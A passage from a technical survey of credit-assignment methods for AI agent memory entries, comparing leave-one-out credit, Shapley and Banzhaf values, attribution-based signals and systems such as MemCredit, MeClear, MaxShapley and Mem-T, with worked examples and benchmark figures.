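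BEAM's estimator, a 7-billion-parameter model with a small set of trainable weights, predicts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the task and the entry instead of keeping these tallies. The same entry can therefore have a high value for one task and a low one for another. Training moves the mean towards the target $y_i$ and narrows the distribution. It also pushes entries with higher credit above those with lower credit from the same task, and shrinks evidence that conflicts with the target. When BEAM ranks candidates, it draws a random value from each distribution instead of using the mean, so it still occasionally tries entries with little evidence.

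BEAM averaged 53.4% across five benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, compared with 49.5% for the next best memory system and 48.2% with no memory. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 54.6%, 52.1% and 48.6%. Some of that gain comes from extra computation, because BEAM makes several attempts at each task and has a judge choose among them. When Xu and colleagues gave three rival systems the same number of attempts and the same judge, BEAM still scored higher on both benchmarks tested.

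In an ablation, Xu and colleagues replaced each leave-one-out comparison with a test of the entry alone against an empty context, and accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. That makes sense for an agent that reads up to three entries at a time, since leave-one-out credit measures what each entry adds to the others the agent read with it.

### MemCredit: varying the other entries

That company changes from task to task, and a credit measured in one set of entries may be wrong for another. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, therefore measure an entry against many different reference contexts, meaning sets of other entries that the agent reads alongside it. If $S$ is the reference context and $V(S)$ the expected result, the credit is

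$$\Delta_i(S) = V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)$$

$\Delta$ measures the effect of an entry alone when $S$ is empty, and it is the entry's leave-one-out credit when $S$ contains every other candidate. For the nurse's first allergy entry, $\Delta$ is 0.6 when $S$ lacks the duplicate and 0 when $S$ contains it. For the first half of the door code, $\Delta$ is 0.4 when $S$ contains the other half and 0 otherwise.

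The main experiments use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The entries are pieces of the agent's own history, such as earlier observations and failed actions. MemCredit samples reference contexts of different sizes by filling up to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the space that the entry being credited leaves in a 500-token budget. It adds other entries in random order as long as they fit. For a 60-token entry at the 50% level, the whole context, including that entry, can be up to 280 tokens long.

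It then restores the environment to the same saved state twice and has the frozen agent choose an action, once with the entry in its context and once without it. ALFWorld is deterministic, so the researchers could rebuild each state and discard any that didn't match. An action scores +1 if it completes the task, −1 if the environment doesn't allow it or it repeats a failed action, and 0 otherwise. The entry's credit is the difference between the two scores.

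Guo and colleagues collected 1,041 of these interventions from 45 tasks. The entry had no measurable effect in 86.9% of them, and the mean credit was 0.054. Credit averaged 0.176 just after a failure and 0.029 elsewhere. These figures come from removing one entry from the full set of candidates, so some entries may have shown no effect because a duplicate remained.

Other entries probably get zero credit because of how the scoring works. Most useful actions in a household task don't finish it immediately, so an entry that leads the agent from a pointless action to a helpful one usually gets zero. An entry that stops the agent from repeating a failed action earns credit right away. Credit is therefore concentrated after failures partly because that is where the score can detect an entry's effect. The score measures how an entry affects the next action, and only indirectly whether it helps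 the task eventually succeed.

Overall, an entry's similarity to the current situation was almost uncorrelated with its credit (−0.011). The correlation was −0.191 in a small group of heavily sampled tasks and +0.135 in a broader group.

Replaying every decision would be far too slow for an agent in use, so MemCredit trains a set of decision trees to predict the credits. The predictor takes as input the situation, the entry and the entries already selected. MemCredit starts from an empty context and repeatedly adds the entry with the highest predicted credit per token, updating its predictions each time. This handles duplicates well, because the second allergy entry loses its value once the first is added. But the method can miss entries that are useful only together, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Neither half of the door code adds anything to an empty context, so even a perfect predictor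 would leave both out.

The predictions correlate only weakly with the measured credits on unseen tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.220. They still do better than a predictor that used only relevance and age (−0.031) and one trained on shuffled credits (0.048).

On 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks with 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.57% with MemCredit and 65.67% with BM25, a standard search method that ranks entries by the words they share with the query. With 750 tokens, it completed 90.30% with MemCredit and 81.34% with BM25. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, MemCredit scored 0.612 and BM25 scored 0.407, though MemCredit used only about a quarter as many memory tokens.

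BM25 is a fairly weak baseline, though. The strongest alternative at 500 tokens, a fixed-rule system called MemArbiter, completed 82.84% of tasks. MemCredit's 3.7-point lead over it is modest, since repeat runs of the same setup can differ by up to 3 points. A variant of MemCredit with extra information about failures came closer, at 84.33%. MemCredit's advantage over BM25 also depends somewhat on the agent. It held for three other models, but with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 50 steps, BM25 did marginally better.

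### Choosing entries is not training a writer

BEAM, MemCredit and Srivastava's method all use credit to choose which entries to read. None of them feeds the credit back to the model that writes the entries, so their results don't show that leave-one-out credit would teach a model to write better ones.

The same error also has different consequences in selection and training. If a selector gives entry 2 no value because entry 1 is already in the context, the agent loses nothing, and entry 2 stays in the bank. If training gives both allergy entries zero, the writer gets no reward for recording the allergy in that run. It would still get 0.6 in runs where it recorded the allergy only once, so over many runs it should learn to keep a single copy. This saves space but leaves no backup if a later update deletes the copy or the retriever misses it.

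### Paired runs by other researchers

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to an independent check of these credits. Each entry records one page that a web agent visited. A frozen reader answers a later question with and without the entry, and four other pages stay in its context both times. The entry's writer never sees the question, so it can't copy the answer into the entry.

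They tested 60 entries on 1,157 entry-question pairs. The entry made no difference in 84.8% of them, close to MemCredit's figure on a very different task. But many of these null results are weak evidence about the entry's value, because even when an entry contained the answer, the reader failed both with and without it 53% of the time.

On average, an entry raised the score by 0.33 more on questions whose answer it contained than on comparable questions (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). Yang and colleagues chose those questions using the correct answers, so this result mainly confirms that the method can detect an effect. However, the difference was about as large, at 0.37, when a model made the selection without seeing the answers. Similarity again predicted the measured benefit poorly, with a correlation of only 0.09.

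The comparison of ways to store a page matters more for a writer. On questions that the page could answer, the full page gave an advantage of 0.32, but a summary written without knowledge of the question gave only 0.06. Summaries that happened to keep the answer did much better than the rest, so the main problem seems to be what the writer left out. Full pages are much longer, though, averaging 9,228 tokens against 323 for summaries. On the two coding benchmarks tested, even full records had no measurable effect.

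In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) removed the whole memory instead of single entries. Their system stores corrections to failed actions after checking them with tools such as proof checkers and test suites. They ran 120 tasks in each of five domains with and without the memory, and counted the tasks it rescued (those that succeeded only with it) and the tasks it broke (those that succeeded only without it). Over the 600 pairs of runs, rescued tasks outnumbered broken ones by 94, compared with 13 for ReasoningBank, a system that stores general strategies. In formal verification, the memory rescued 17 tasks and broke 11. The net gain of 6 hides the broken tasks, and an entry's average credit can hide harm in the same way.

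While building the memory, Pu and colleagues judge individual entries with less computation because they don't rerun the task. The agent drafts an action before it sees an entry. An entry that doesn't change the draft counts as neutral, and one that does counts as beneficial if the agent solves the task. However, this method also credits the entry when the original draft would have worked.

### Reruns and noise

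Leave-one-out credit needs one full run of each task and another for every entry removed. Most entries can be skipped, because deleting one that the retriever didn't return normally changes nothing. With 200 entries in the bank and three retrieved per task, each task needs four runs instead of 201. BEAM does the extra runs as it goes along, and MemCredit does them in advance to train its predictor. Srivastava's method does them before every answer, generating two trial answers for each candidate and one without memory.

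Noise increases the number of runs needed. If the agent succeeds half the time with or without a certain entry, reducing the standard error of the entry's average credit to 0.05 takes 200 pairs of independent runs. BEAM and MemCredit run each comparison once. BEAM also subtracts the result of each rerun for a task from the result of the same full run, so a lucky success in the full run raises every entry's credit.

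Setting the model to its most deterministic mode doesn't remove the problem. Yang and colleagues did this and got identical results when they repeated a comparison within one session. But when they resent the same 1,124 requests a day later, 82 of the scores changed. Moving an entry within the context also changed about 10% of the verdicts on whether it had helped, hurt or done nothing. Even a randomly chosen page turned 11.8% of wrong answers into right ones and 14.5% of right answers into wrong ones, though some of those pages contained something useful.

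Average credits are much more reliable than individual credits of +1 or −1. The advantage of entries that contained the answer was 0.33 originally, 0.50 in a new session and 0.60 with a different reader. MemCredit's predictor learns from individual credits, and its rank correlation of 0.220 is also measured against them. The low correlation may therefore be partly due to unreliable credits, since no predictor can anticipate a result that would change on a rerun.

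## Shapley values for memory entries

Leave-one-out credit measures what an entry adds only when every other entry is present. The Shapley value averages what the entry adds across many combinations of the other entries, from none of them to all of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members.

### Averaging over orderings

An entry's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that entry is added to the memory bank. The average covers all possible orders of adding the entries one at a time, starting from an empty bank.

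If the nurse's five entries enter the bank in the order 5, 3, 2, 4, 1, the bus remark (entry 5) and the first half of the door code (entry 3) add nothing. Entry 2 adds 0.6, entry 4 completes the code and adds 0.4, and entry 1 adds nothing because the bank already contains the allergy from entry 2.

Five entries have 120 orders, but we don't need to go through them all. Entry 1 adds 0.6 when it comes before entry 2 and nothing otherwise. This happens in half of the orders, so its value is 0.3. Entry 3 adds 0.4 only when it comes after entry 4, which also happens in half of the orders, so its value is 0.2.

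One can write the same average as a sum over subsets. For a bank $B$ of $n$ entries,

$$\phi_e = \sum_{S \subseteq B \setminus \{e\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the entries in $S$ come before $e$.

| Entry | Leave-one-out credit | Score with this entry alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (allergy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
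| 2 (allergy, same fact) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 (first half of door code) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 (second half of door code) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 (bus) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Here the Shapley value is halfway between the other two credits. This is always true when entries interact only in pairs, but it can fail when they interact in larger groups. With a third copy of the allergy entry, each copy would still get 0 from one test and 0.6 from the other, but its Shapley value would be 0.2 instead of the midpoint, 0.3.

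Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four of these conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the full bank's score minus the empty bank's score.
- Symmetry: two entries get the same credit if they add the same amount to every set of other entries.
- Null player: an entry that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: the credit for two tasks together is the sum of the credits for each.

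Leave-one-out credit satisfies all of these except efficiency.

The axioms specify how to divide a total, so a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of a deletion. Entry 1 has a value of 0.3, but deleting it alone doesn't reduce task success, and deleting both allergy entries reduces it by 0.6.

Shapley values also don't capture a note's effect on which other notes get written. In the earlier three-note example, the rash note led the agent to ask the question that produced the penicillin note. But adding the rash note to any set of finished notes doesn't change the agent's success, so its Shapley value and its leave-one-out credit are both 0.

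### MeClear: finding duplicated mistakes

*MeClear* uses Shapley values to find retrieved entries that make an agent answer wrongly. For each question, the system goes through four steps:

1. The retriever returns five entries. The system freezes this set, so later runs differ only in which of these entries the agent reads.
2. The agent answers again without each entry in turn. The results label entries as helpful, harmful or inconclusive, but the system doesn't drop any of them yet.
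3. The system draws 16 random orders, adds the entries in each order and averages the changes in score. It saves the score of each subset for reuse.
4. Entries with an average below −0.05 become candidates for removal. The system tries removing the worst one, then the worst two, and so on. Among the removals that make the answer correct, it chooses the one with the largest gain, and the smallest if there is a tie. If none works, the agent reads all the entries.

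The removal applies only to that question. The entries stay in the bank because they may help with another one.

All of this requires scoring trial answers for correctness, which a deployed agent usually can't do. This is less of a problem when training a writer, since the training questions come with answers.

The case for going beyond leave-one-out rests on a short theorem. Suppose entries $i$ and $j$ are harmful and interchangeable, so that the score falls by $\Delta$ if at least one of them is present:

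$$v(S) = u(S \setminus \{i,j\}) - \Delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[S \text{ contains } i \text{ or } j]$$

Here $u$ is the score that the other entries would produce on their own. When both $i$ and $j$ are in the context, removing either one leaves the other, and the score stays $\Delta$ below $u$, so both get zero leave-one-out credit. When entries are added in a random order, the first of the two lowers the score by $\Delta$ and the second changes nothing. Each comes first half of the time, so each has a Shapley value of $-\Delta/2$. By the same argument, each of $r$ such entries gets $-\Delta/r$.

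The proof assumes that the harm is the same whatever else the agent reads. In practice, a false entry can spoil an answer only if the agent would otherwise get it right. Suppose the agent needs one good entry to answer, and either of two false entries makes it fail. Each false entry then lowers the score only when it is added after the good entry and before the other false one. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is −1/6 instead of −1/2.

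In a published example that fits this pattern, two paraphrases of the same wrong answer each lowered the score from 1 to 0, and their estimated values were −0.281 and −0.156. Both are much closer to zero than −0.5, and the difference between the two estimates is probably due at least partly to the small number of orders.

To test the method, the researchers took 368 LoCoMo questions that the agent reliably answered correctly, added false entries to its memory, and kept 745 cases in which these had the intended effect. In 375 cases, one false entry caused the failure. In 285 redundant cases, there were two false entries and either alone was enough to cause it. In the other 85, two entries were harmless separately but caused a failure together.

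| Cases | Faulty entries found: leave-one-out | Faulty entries found: MeClear | Tasks recovered: leave-one-out | Tasks recovered: MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 745 | 38.3% | 85.9% | 56.8% | 82.3% |
| One fault | 68.3% | 83.2% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Redundant faults | 12.3% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 68.4% |

MeClear found 87.1% of the faulty entries in the 85 joint cases. The three group figures average 83.8% when weighted by the number of faults, so at least one of the published numbers must be slightly wrong.

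Nearly all of the gain in recovered tasks comes from the redundant cases, which the researchers selected because removing one fault wouldn't help. The experiment confirms that the blind spot exists and that testing more subsets mostly removes it, but it gives little evidence of how often real memory banks contain duplicated mistakes.

MeClear also flagged an average of 0.62 harmless entries per case for removal, and it identified the exact set of faulty entries in 47.0% of cases. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the results of random deletions, recovered 81.5% of tasks, which is not clearly different from MeClear's result. The gain over leave-one-out may therefore come more from testing many subsets than from Shapley's particular weights.

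### Sixteen orders or all 32 subsets

*MeClear* includes a guarantee for the sampling. With $K$ entries and $L$ random orders, the probability that any entry's estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$2K\exp\left(-\frac{L\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

For five entries and 16 orders, the bound is $10\exp(-8\varepsilon^2)$. It is above 1, and therefore useless, for any error smaller than about 0.54. It falls to 5% only for an error of 0.81, although the credits lie between −1 and 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence would take 4,239 random orders, but only 120 different orders exist.

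Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. In the theorem's setting with $\Delta = 1$, each order gives an entry either −1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average over 16 orders has a standard error of 0.125. In practice, increasing the number of orders from four to 16 still raised the share of faulty entries found from 67.6% to 85.9%.

Sampling is unnecessary with five entries, because they have only 32 subsets. The leave-one-out runs and 16 random orders cover about 28 of these on average, so about four more runs would give the exact Shapley values. In the published examples, the researchers added two faulty entries to the five retrieved ones, for a total of seven entries and 128 subsets. The same procedure covers about half of those, so running them all would roughly double the work.

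Running every subset of entries removes the error from sampling the orders in which entries are added, but the exact Shapley values are still noisy if the agent or the judging model would give a different result on a rerun.

### Splitting and copying entries

A writer trained on these credits might learn to change how it divides information among entries. Storing the four digits of the door code in separate entries earns a total leave-one-out credit of 1.6, as seen earlier, while storing the whole code in one entry would earn 0.4. In general, splitting one needed fact into $k$ entries multiplies its total leave-one-out credit by $k$.

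The Shapley total stays at 0.4. In any order, only the last digit to arrive raises the score, so each digit averages 0.1.

Copying has the opposite effect on leave-one-out credit. A single allergy entry gets 0.6, but once the writer stores a second copy, each copy gets 0. The Shapley total stays at 0.6, with 0.3 for each copy. If one writer produced the whole bank, neither splitting nor copying can raise the writer's Shapley total, which depends only on the scores of the full and empty banks.

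Duplicate entries can shift credit when several sources compete for it, such as two agents that write to the same bank. Suppose agents A and B each record the allergy, so each gets 0.3. If A then stores a second copy, the three interchangeable entries get 0.2 each. A's total rises to 0.4 and B's falls to 0.2, although the bank is no more useful than before.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. Suppose entries have diminishing returns, meaning that an entry never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Then a contributor who copies their own entry never lowers their Shapley total, and can raise it.

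Each half of the door code adds more once the other is in the bank, so the halves don't have diminishing returns. If A stores the first half and B the second, adding a second copy of A's half lowers A's share, because B's entry is then more likely to come after a copy of A's half and complete the code. Splitting A's half into two single digits raises A's share, because one of A's entries is then more likely to come last and complete the code.

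| What A does | A's share if B stored the same fact | A's share if B stored the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Stores one entry | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stores it twice | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Splits it into two needed parts | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) argue in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that Shapley values penalise redundancy, because each of many similar documents gets little credit. The penalty applies to each document, but a contributor who owns several of them receives their combined credit.

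The Banzhaf value offers some protection against copying. It averages an entry's added value over all subsets with equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to each subset size. Han and colleagues show that a first copy leaves its owner's Banzhaf total unchanged and further copies never raise it. In the allergy example, A would keep 0.3 after making one copy and fall to 0.225 after making two. But the credits no longer add up to the score. After A's first copy, B's credit falls to 0.15, so A and B together get 0.45 for a task that scored 0.6.

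Estimating Banzhaf values can also take fewer runs. *MemTrial* (2026), which studies when investment agents should trust their memory, estimates the effects of four factors from eight of their 16 combinations. The result equals the Banzhaf value if one three-way interaction is negligible.

### Banks that never occur

Entry 1's Shapley value of 0.3 comes entirely from sets that don't contain entry 2. If the writer always stores both, those sets never occur, and it is not obvious why they should affect the credit. Behnam also points out that a deployed agent can't go back and try sets of entries that it never retrieved together. Even where one can run such sets, the reader may respond oddly to them. Most subsets are missing several entries, so Chen and colleagues' objection to unrealistic contexts applies more strongly here than to a single deletion.

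The best reply is that a second copy is useful as a backup, which leave-one-out credit gives no value at all.

In reliability engineering, the Barlow-Proschan index of a component is the probability that its failure is the one that causes the system to fail. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) notes that this index equals the Shapley value when component lifetimes are independent and identically distributed. Similarly, if later updates delete memory entries one by one in a random order, an entry's Shapley value is the average drop in the score when it is deleted.

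A real memory bank doesn't usually lose everything, though. Suppose each of the other entries survives independently with probability $q$. Having entry 1 then raises the average score by $0.6(1-q)$, because entry 1 matters only if entry 2 is gone. Having entry 3 raises the average score by $0.4q$, because entry 3 is useful only if entry 4 is still there.

| Chance that each other entry survives | Credit for each allergy entry | Credit for each door entry |
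|---|---|---|
| 100% (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 50% (Banzhaf value) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0% (entry alone) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average over all chances from 0% to 100% (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The Shapley value gives credit to backups, but it treats survival rates of 10% and 90% as equally likely. If entries usually survive, it greatly overstates what a duplicate is worth. Someone who knew the actual rate could use the corresponding row instead, but the credits would no longer add up to the score.

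Entries may also be lost together. A single bad update could delete both allergy entries, and the second copy would then give no protection. *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (2011) extends the index to components with dependent lifetimes. Applying this to a memory bank would require data on which entries tend to disappear together.

### Valuing entries with fewer runs

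The number of subsets doubles with every entry, so computing exact Shapley values for 20 retrieved entries would take over a million runs. Behnam proves that records of past tasks can't replace these runs if the retriever always returns the same number of entries. Suppose it always returns two. Raising the estimated value of every entry by 0.1 and lowering the estimated score of an empty context by 0.2 would leave every prediction the same, so the records couldn't show which estimates were right.

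Behnam's system, LEDGER, instead varies the number of entries retrieved and fills some of the places with relevant entries that the agent has rarely seen. On a shared bank built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, this raised the share of entries with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On LoCoMo, the same retrieval rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points. But these tests use the simplest version of the model, in which each entry adds a fixed amount. Duplicates and door codes break that assumption, and when it holds, leave-one-out credit equals the Shapley value.

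Research on paying publishers for AI-generated answers has produced other shortcuts. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid rerunning the answering model. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources $I$ is then

$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{i,j}$$

where $v_{i,j}$ is source $i$'s support for point $j$ and $w_j$ is that point's weight. Only the best source counts for each point.

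This form makes the exact Shapley value easy to calculate. Suppose two sources support a point with scores of 1.0 and 0.6. They share the first 0.6 equally, and the higher-scoring source keeps the remaining 0.4, so they get 0.7 and 0.3. With more sources, one sorts the scores and divides each increase, starting from zero, equally among the sources that reach it.

The researchers tested this on nearly 300 questions with six sources each. On one of the three datasets, the overlap between the top-ranked sources and those that human annotators had marked as relevant was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used 5.4% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed. Rerunning the model is also not fully reliable. In one test, the judging model gave two answers with the same meaning average scores of 0.3 and 1.0.

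The formula works well for duplicate memory entries but badly for entries that are useful only together. Suppose two entries each hold half of the door code 4719. If the full code is one key point, having both entries is worth no more than having the higher-scoring one. If each half is a separate key point, one entry earns credit even when the other is missing and the agent can't open the door. Another limitation is that the method measures whether an entry supports the answer, even though the agent might have given the same answer without it.

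Patel and colleagues suggest a variant that gives extra value when several sources confirm the same point. They warn that this makes sense only if the sources are independent, since it would otherwise reward copies. In a memory bank, it would likewise reward entries that paraphrase each other.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan keep the reruns but test fewer items. They use language models to summarise Amazon reviews and score the summaries for coverage. With eight reviews, an exact calculation needs 255 summaries. For a question about a wireless controller's quality, the most useful review received 1.83 points and the least useful 0.17.

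Their method, Cluster Shapley, groups reviews with similar text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). It calculates a Shapley value for each group and divides it equally among the members. Three groups would need only seven summaries. Each review's error combines the error from grouping and splitting equally with the review's equal share of any error in the group's value. Simpler rules did poorly when compared with exact Shapley values. Splitting the credit equally among all eight reviews was off by more than 150% on average, and splitting it by relevance was off by more than 30%.

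Grouping could assign the wrong credit in a memory bank, where an outdated entry often looks much like its replacement. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is no longer allergic to penicillin" might end up in one group and get the same credit, although one helps and the other does harm. Grouping also doesn't stop agents from gaining credit by copying entries, because an agent with two of the three entries in a group still gets two thirds of the group's credit.

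### Separating skill from luck

These methods all value finished entries or documents. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) instead calculates Shapley values for an agent's actions, which allows later steps to change. Applied to the rash and penicillin notes, with "no write" as the alternative, this method would split the 0.6 equally between the two writes, whereas separate action counterfactuals gave each write the full 0.6.

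The researchers are mainly concerned that an outcome depends partly on luck. In one of their test environments, the agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets the reward. On the luck branch, an early coin flip decides this, and the agent's later actions have no effect. If the agent wins on the luck branch, training on the shared outcome still rewards all those later actions.

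The method takes a completed run, replaces some of the actions with new ones drawn from the same policy, and simulates the result. Wherever the state and action match the original run, it reuses the recorded result, including any random outcome. Otherwise, it draws a new result. The change in total reward is the value of that set of actions, and the Shapley formula divides the credit among the actions. On the luck branch, changing a later action doesn't change the coin flip, so that action gets no credit.

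Li and colleagues prove that replacing the shared outcome with each action's credit doesn't change the average training update. The best policy therefore stays the same, and the benefit comes from less noisy updates. Their experiments fit this explanation. Their method did best in the skill-and-luck environment when noise was added, but several existing methods did as well or better without added noise.

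A second test required up to 25 correct actions in a row and offered a smaller immediate reward for giving up. All the existing methods failed once the chain reached 15 steps. The new method kept working beyond 10 steps when combined with replaying important parts of past runs, though its performance also declined on the longest chains. It needed fewer episodes but not less simulation overall, because it simulated 16 alternatives for each real run.

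These are small simulated environments, and a memory bank would be harder to handle. Suppose a colleague sometimes leaves the clinic door open. On those days the agent passes the door task with or without the code, so the code entries deserve no credit. But if the door is shut in the comparison run without those entries, they will seem to have made the difference. For a fair comparison, the door must be open in both runs.

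The method's rule for reusing luck wouldn't do this. Removing a write changes the memory bank, which is part of the state in every later step, so the states would no longer match. The simulation would then draw new results from that point on, including whether the door is open. To apply the idea to memory, someone would have to specify which outside events an entry can't affect and hold those fixed.

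## Credit from retrieval, citation and token attribution

Leave-one-out credit and Shapley values both require extra runs in which some entries are missing. A memory system can instead assign credit using records of the original run, such as which entries the retriever returned and which ones the reader cited. Several groups use such records to train a writer or to decide which entries to retrieve next. This method needs little extra computation, but it can give credit to entries that made no difference.

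### Four facts about an entry

To say that an agent "used" an entry can mean any of four things:

- The retriever returned it.
- The reader cited it.
- It changed the probability of the reader's answer.
- The task would have failed without it.

Suppose in session 2 the retriever returns both allergy entries for the allergy task. For the door task, it returns both halves of the code and the remark about the bus. The reader cites one allergy entry and both halves of the code.

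| Entry | Retriever returned it | Reader cited it | Changed the answer's probability | Task fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (allergy) | Yes | Yes | Slightly | No |
| 2 (allergy, same fact) | Yes | No | Slightly | No |
| 3 (first half of door code) | Yes | Yes | A lot | Yes |
| 4 (second half of door code) | Yes | Yes | A lot | Yes |
| 5 (bus) | Yes | No | No | No |

All five entries get credit in the retrieval log, but only two do in the last column. The allergy entries change the probability slightly because the reader's confidence in its answer is a little higher when the fact appears twice.

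Citations are more selective than a retrieval log. Jia and colleagues ask the reader to list the smallest set of entries it used, and they check the list against the log. In their calibration, the reader cited every entry whose deletion changed the answer, but only 65% of the entries it cited changed the answer when deleted. Citations are therefore good for ruling entries out, but a cited entry may still have been unnecessary. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, that a model's citations need not reflect how it produced the answer.

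*MemCalib* (2026) provides an example of measuring the change in probability. It keeps the reader's finished response fixed, changes the memories in the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token, which is a word or part of a word. If $M$ is the original set of memories and $\tilde{M}$ the altered one, the effect on token $y_t$ is

$$d_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, M) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{M})$$

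where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. *MemCalib* uses these differences to decide which tokens of the response should get more of the training signal, so it trains the reader's use of memory and not the writer.

This does compare two cases, but it measures an entry's effect on the wording of the answer, not on its success. Without entry 2, the reader might write "avoid penicillin" instead of "no penicillin". Entry 2 then gets credit for the word "no", although both answers are right. Holding the response fixed also hides some of an entry's influence. Once the response has mentioned penicillin, the reader can predict a second mention without the entry, so only the first mention earns much credit.

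### Attributing an answer to retrieved passages

Researchers had already worked on this problem for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions from retrieved documents. ContextCite (2024) repeatedly removes passages at random and records how likely the original answer is each time. It then fits a linear model that gives each passage a single weight. A large weight means the answer tends to become less likely without that passage.

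The same idea works on the nurse's task scores. An ordinary least-squares fit to all 32 subsets of the five entries gives

$$\hat{F} = 0.05 + 0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if entry $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. These weights are the same as the entries' Banzhaf values. They correctly pick out the four useful entries, but the formula predicts individual cases badly. It predicts 0.35 for entry 1 alone, which really scores 0.6, and 0.25 for half of the door code, which really scores 0. It also predicts that deleting entry 1 from the full bank will lower the score by 0.3, when the score doesn't change at all.

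AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out credit with less computation. In 2025, Nematov and colleagues compared several approximations to the Shapley value for retrieved documents, and Randl and colleagues have since developed another. Randl's group generates an answer from all the documents, holds it fixed, and measures its probability given different subsets of the documents. They test up to ten subsets per document, which is enough to cover all 32 subsets of five documents. When they can't test every subset, they sample subsets and pair each with its complement. They then fit the Shapley approximation to many samples of these results and average the estimates, which gives each document a separate value for each token of the answer.

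Their results suggest that retrieval logs are a poor guide to which documents a reader used. Use was almost all-or-nothing, as relevant documents consistently got high values and the rest got values close to zero. Readers also often ignored the document that the retriever had ranked first, or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some setups, such mismatches among the top three documents affected more than 70% of questions. Giving more credit to higher-ranked entries would therefore not solve the problem.

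Credit can also be based on the model's attention, which determines how strongly it draws on each part of its context. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tracks how strongly retrieval heads, the components that pick out information from the context, attend to each segment of a stored entry. A language model uses this record to correct or improve particular segments after a failed task, or to decide which redundant segments it can safely shorten after a successful one. But a model may attend to a segment even when it would have given the same answer without it.

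All these methods explain the answer the reader gave, whether or not it was right. An entry with the wrong door code would get a large weight for causing a wrong answer. Training a writer therefore requires combining the attribution with a score for the outcome.

### Training a writer on these signals

*Mem-T* trains a model both to write entries and to search for them. For each question, the model runs many searches, and each finished search gets an advantage based on the quality of its answer and how much of the annotated evidence it found. The method then passes these advantages back to the writes. If $A_L$ is the advantage of search $L$ and there are $n$ searches, a write's score is

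$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{L} A_L\,(E + 0.1\,R_L)$$

Here $E$ is 1 if the write operation processed a passage annotated as evidence for the question, and $R_L$ is 1 if search $L$ retrieved the resulting entry. The annotation counts ten times as much as the retrieval record. When a question has no annotated evidence, only the retrieval record counts.

Suppose both allergy entries come from an annotated passage, and a search with an advantage of 1 retrieves entry 1 and the bus remark. That search adds 1.1 to the total for entry 1, 1.0 for entry 2 and 0.1 for the bus remark. Both copies of the allergy get nearly full credit, although either one would have been enough. The bus remark gets a little credit for being retrieved.

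The rule has a less obvious weakness. As the paper describes it, all searches for a question start from the same memory bank, and the method standardises their advantages against each other. Every search may fail if the writer left out the allergy, or succeed if the writer recorded it well. In either case the searches all get the same result, so the advantages contain little information about how well the writer recorded the facts.

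*Mem-T* keeps the top-scoring half of the writes within each type of operation and trains the model to imitate them. The full system reached an F1 score of 58.65 on LoCoMo, compared with 53.56 for a version trained with ordinary GRPO. The score fell to 55.36 without training the writer and to 53.37 without training the search, so training the search helped more.

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits whole types of memory rather than individual writes. Its writer keeps a core profile of the user and separate stores for events, facts and procedures. After each session, a reader answers generated questions about it, and the reward for the whole run is based on the share of correct answers. The system counts how often the questions retrieved entries from each of the three stores, then multiplies the training update for the most-retrieved type by a constant greater than 1. The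 other types keep a weight of 1, including the core profile, which is always in the reader's context.

This rule can't distinguish a good entry from a bad one of the same type. If the questions retrieve nine facts and one procedure, the facts get the larger update even if the reader needed only the procedure. The multiplier also applies when a run scores badly, so the most-retrieved type gets extra blame too.

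MemBuilder scored 84.23% on LoCoMo with a 4-billion-parameter writer, ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the same setup. The researchers trained the writer only on LongMemEval, another benchmark of long conversations. The system also learned from examples written by Claude and from the questions after each session, so the score doesn't show how much the retrieval counts contributed.

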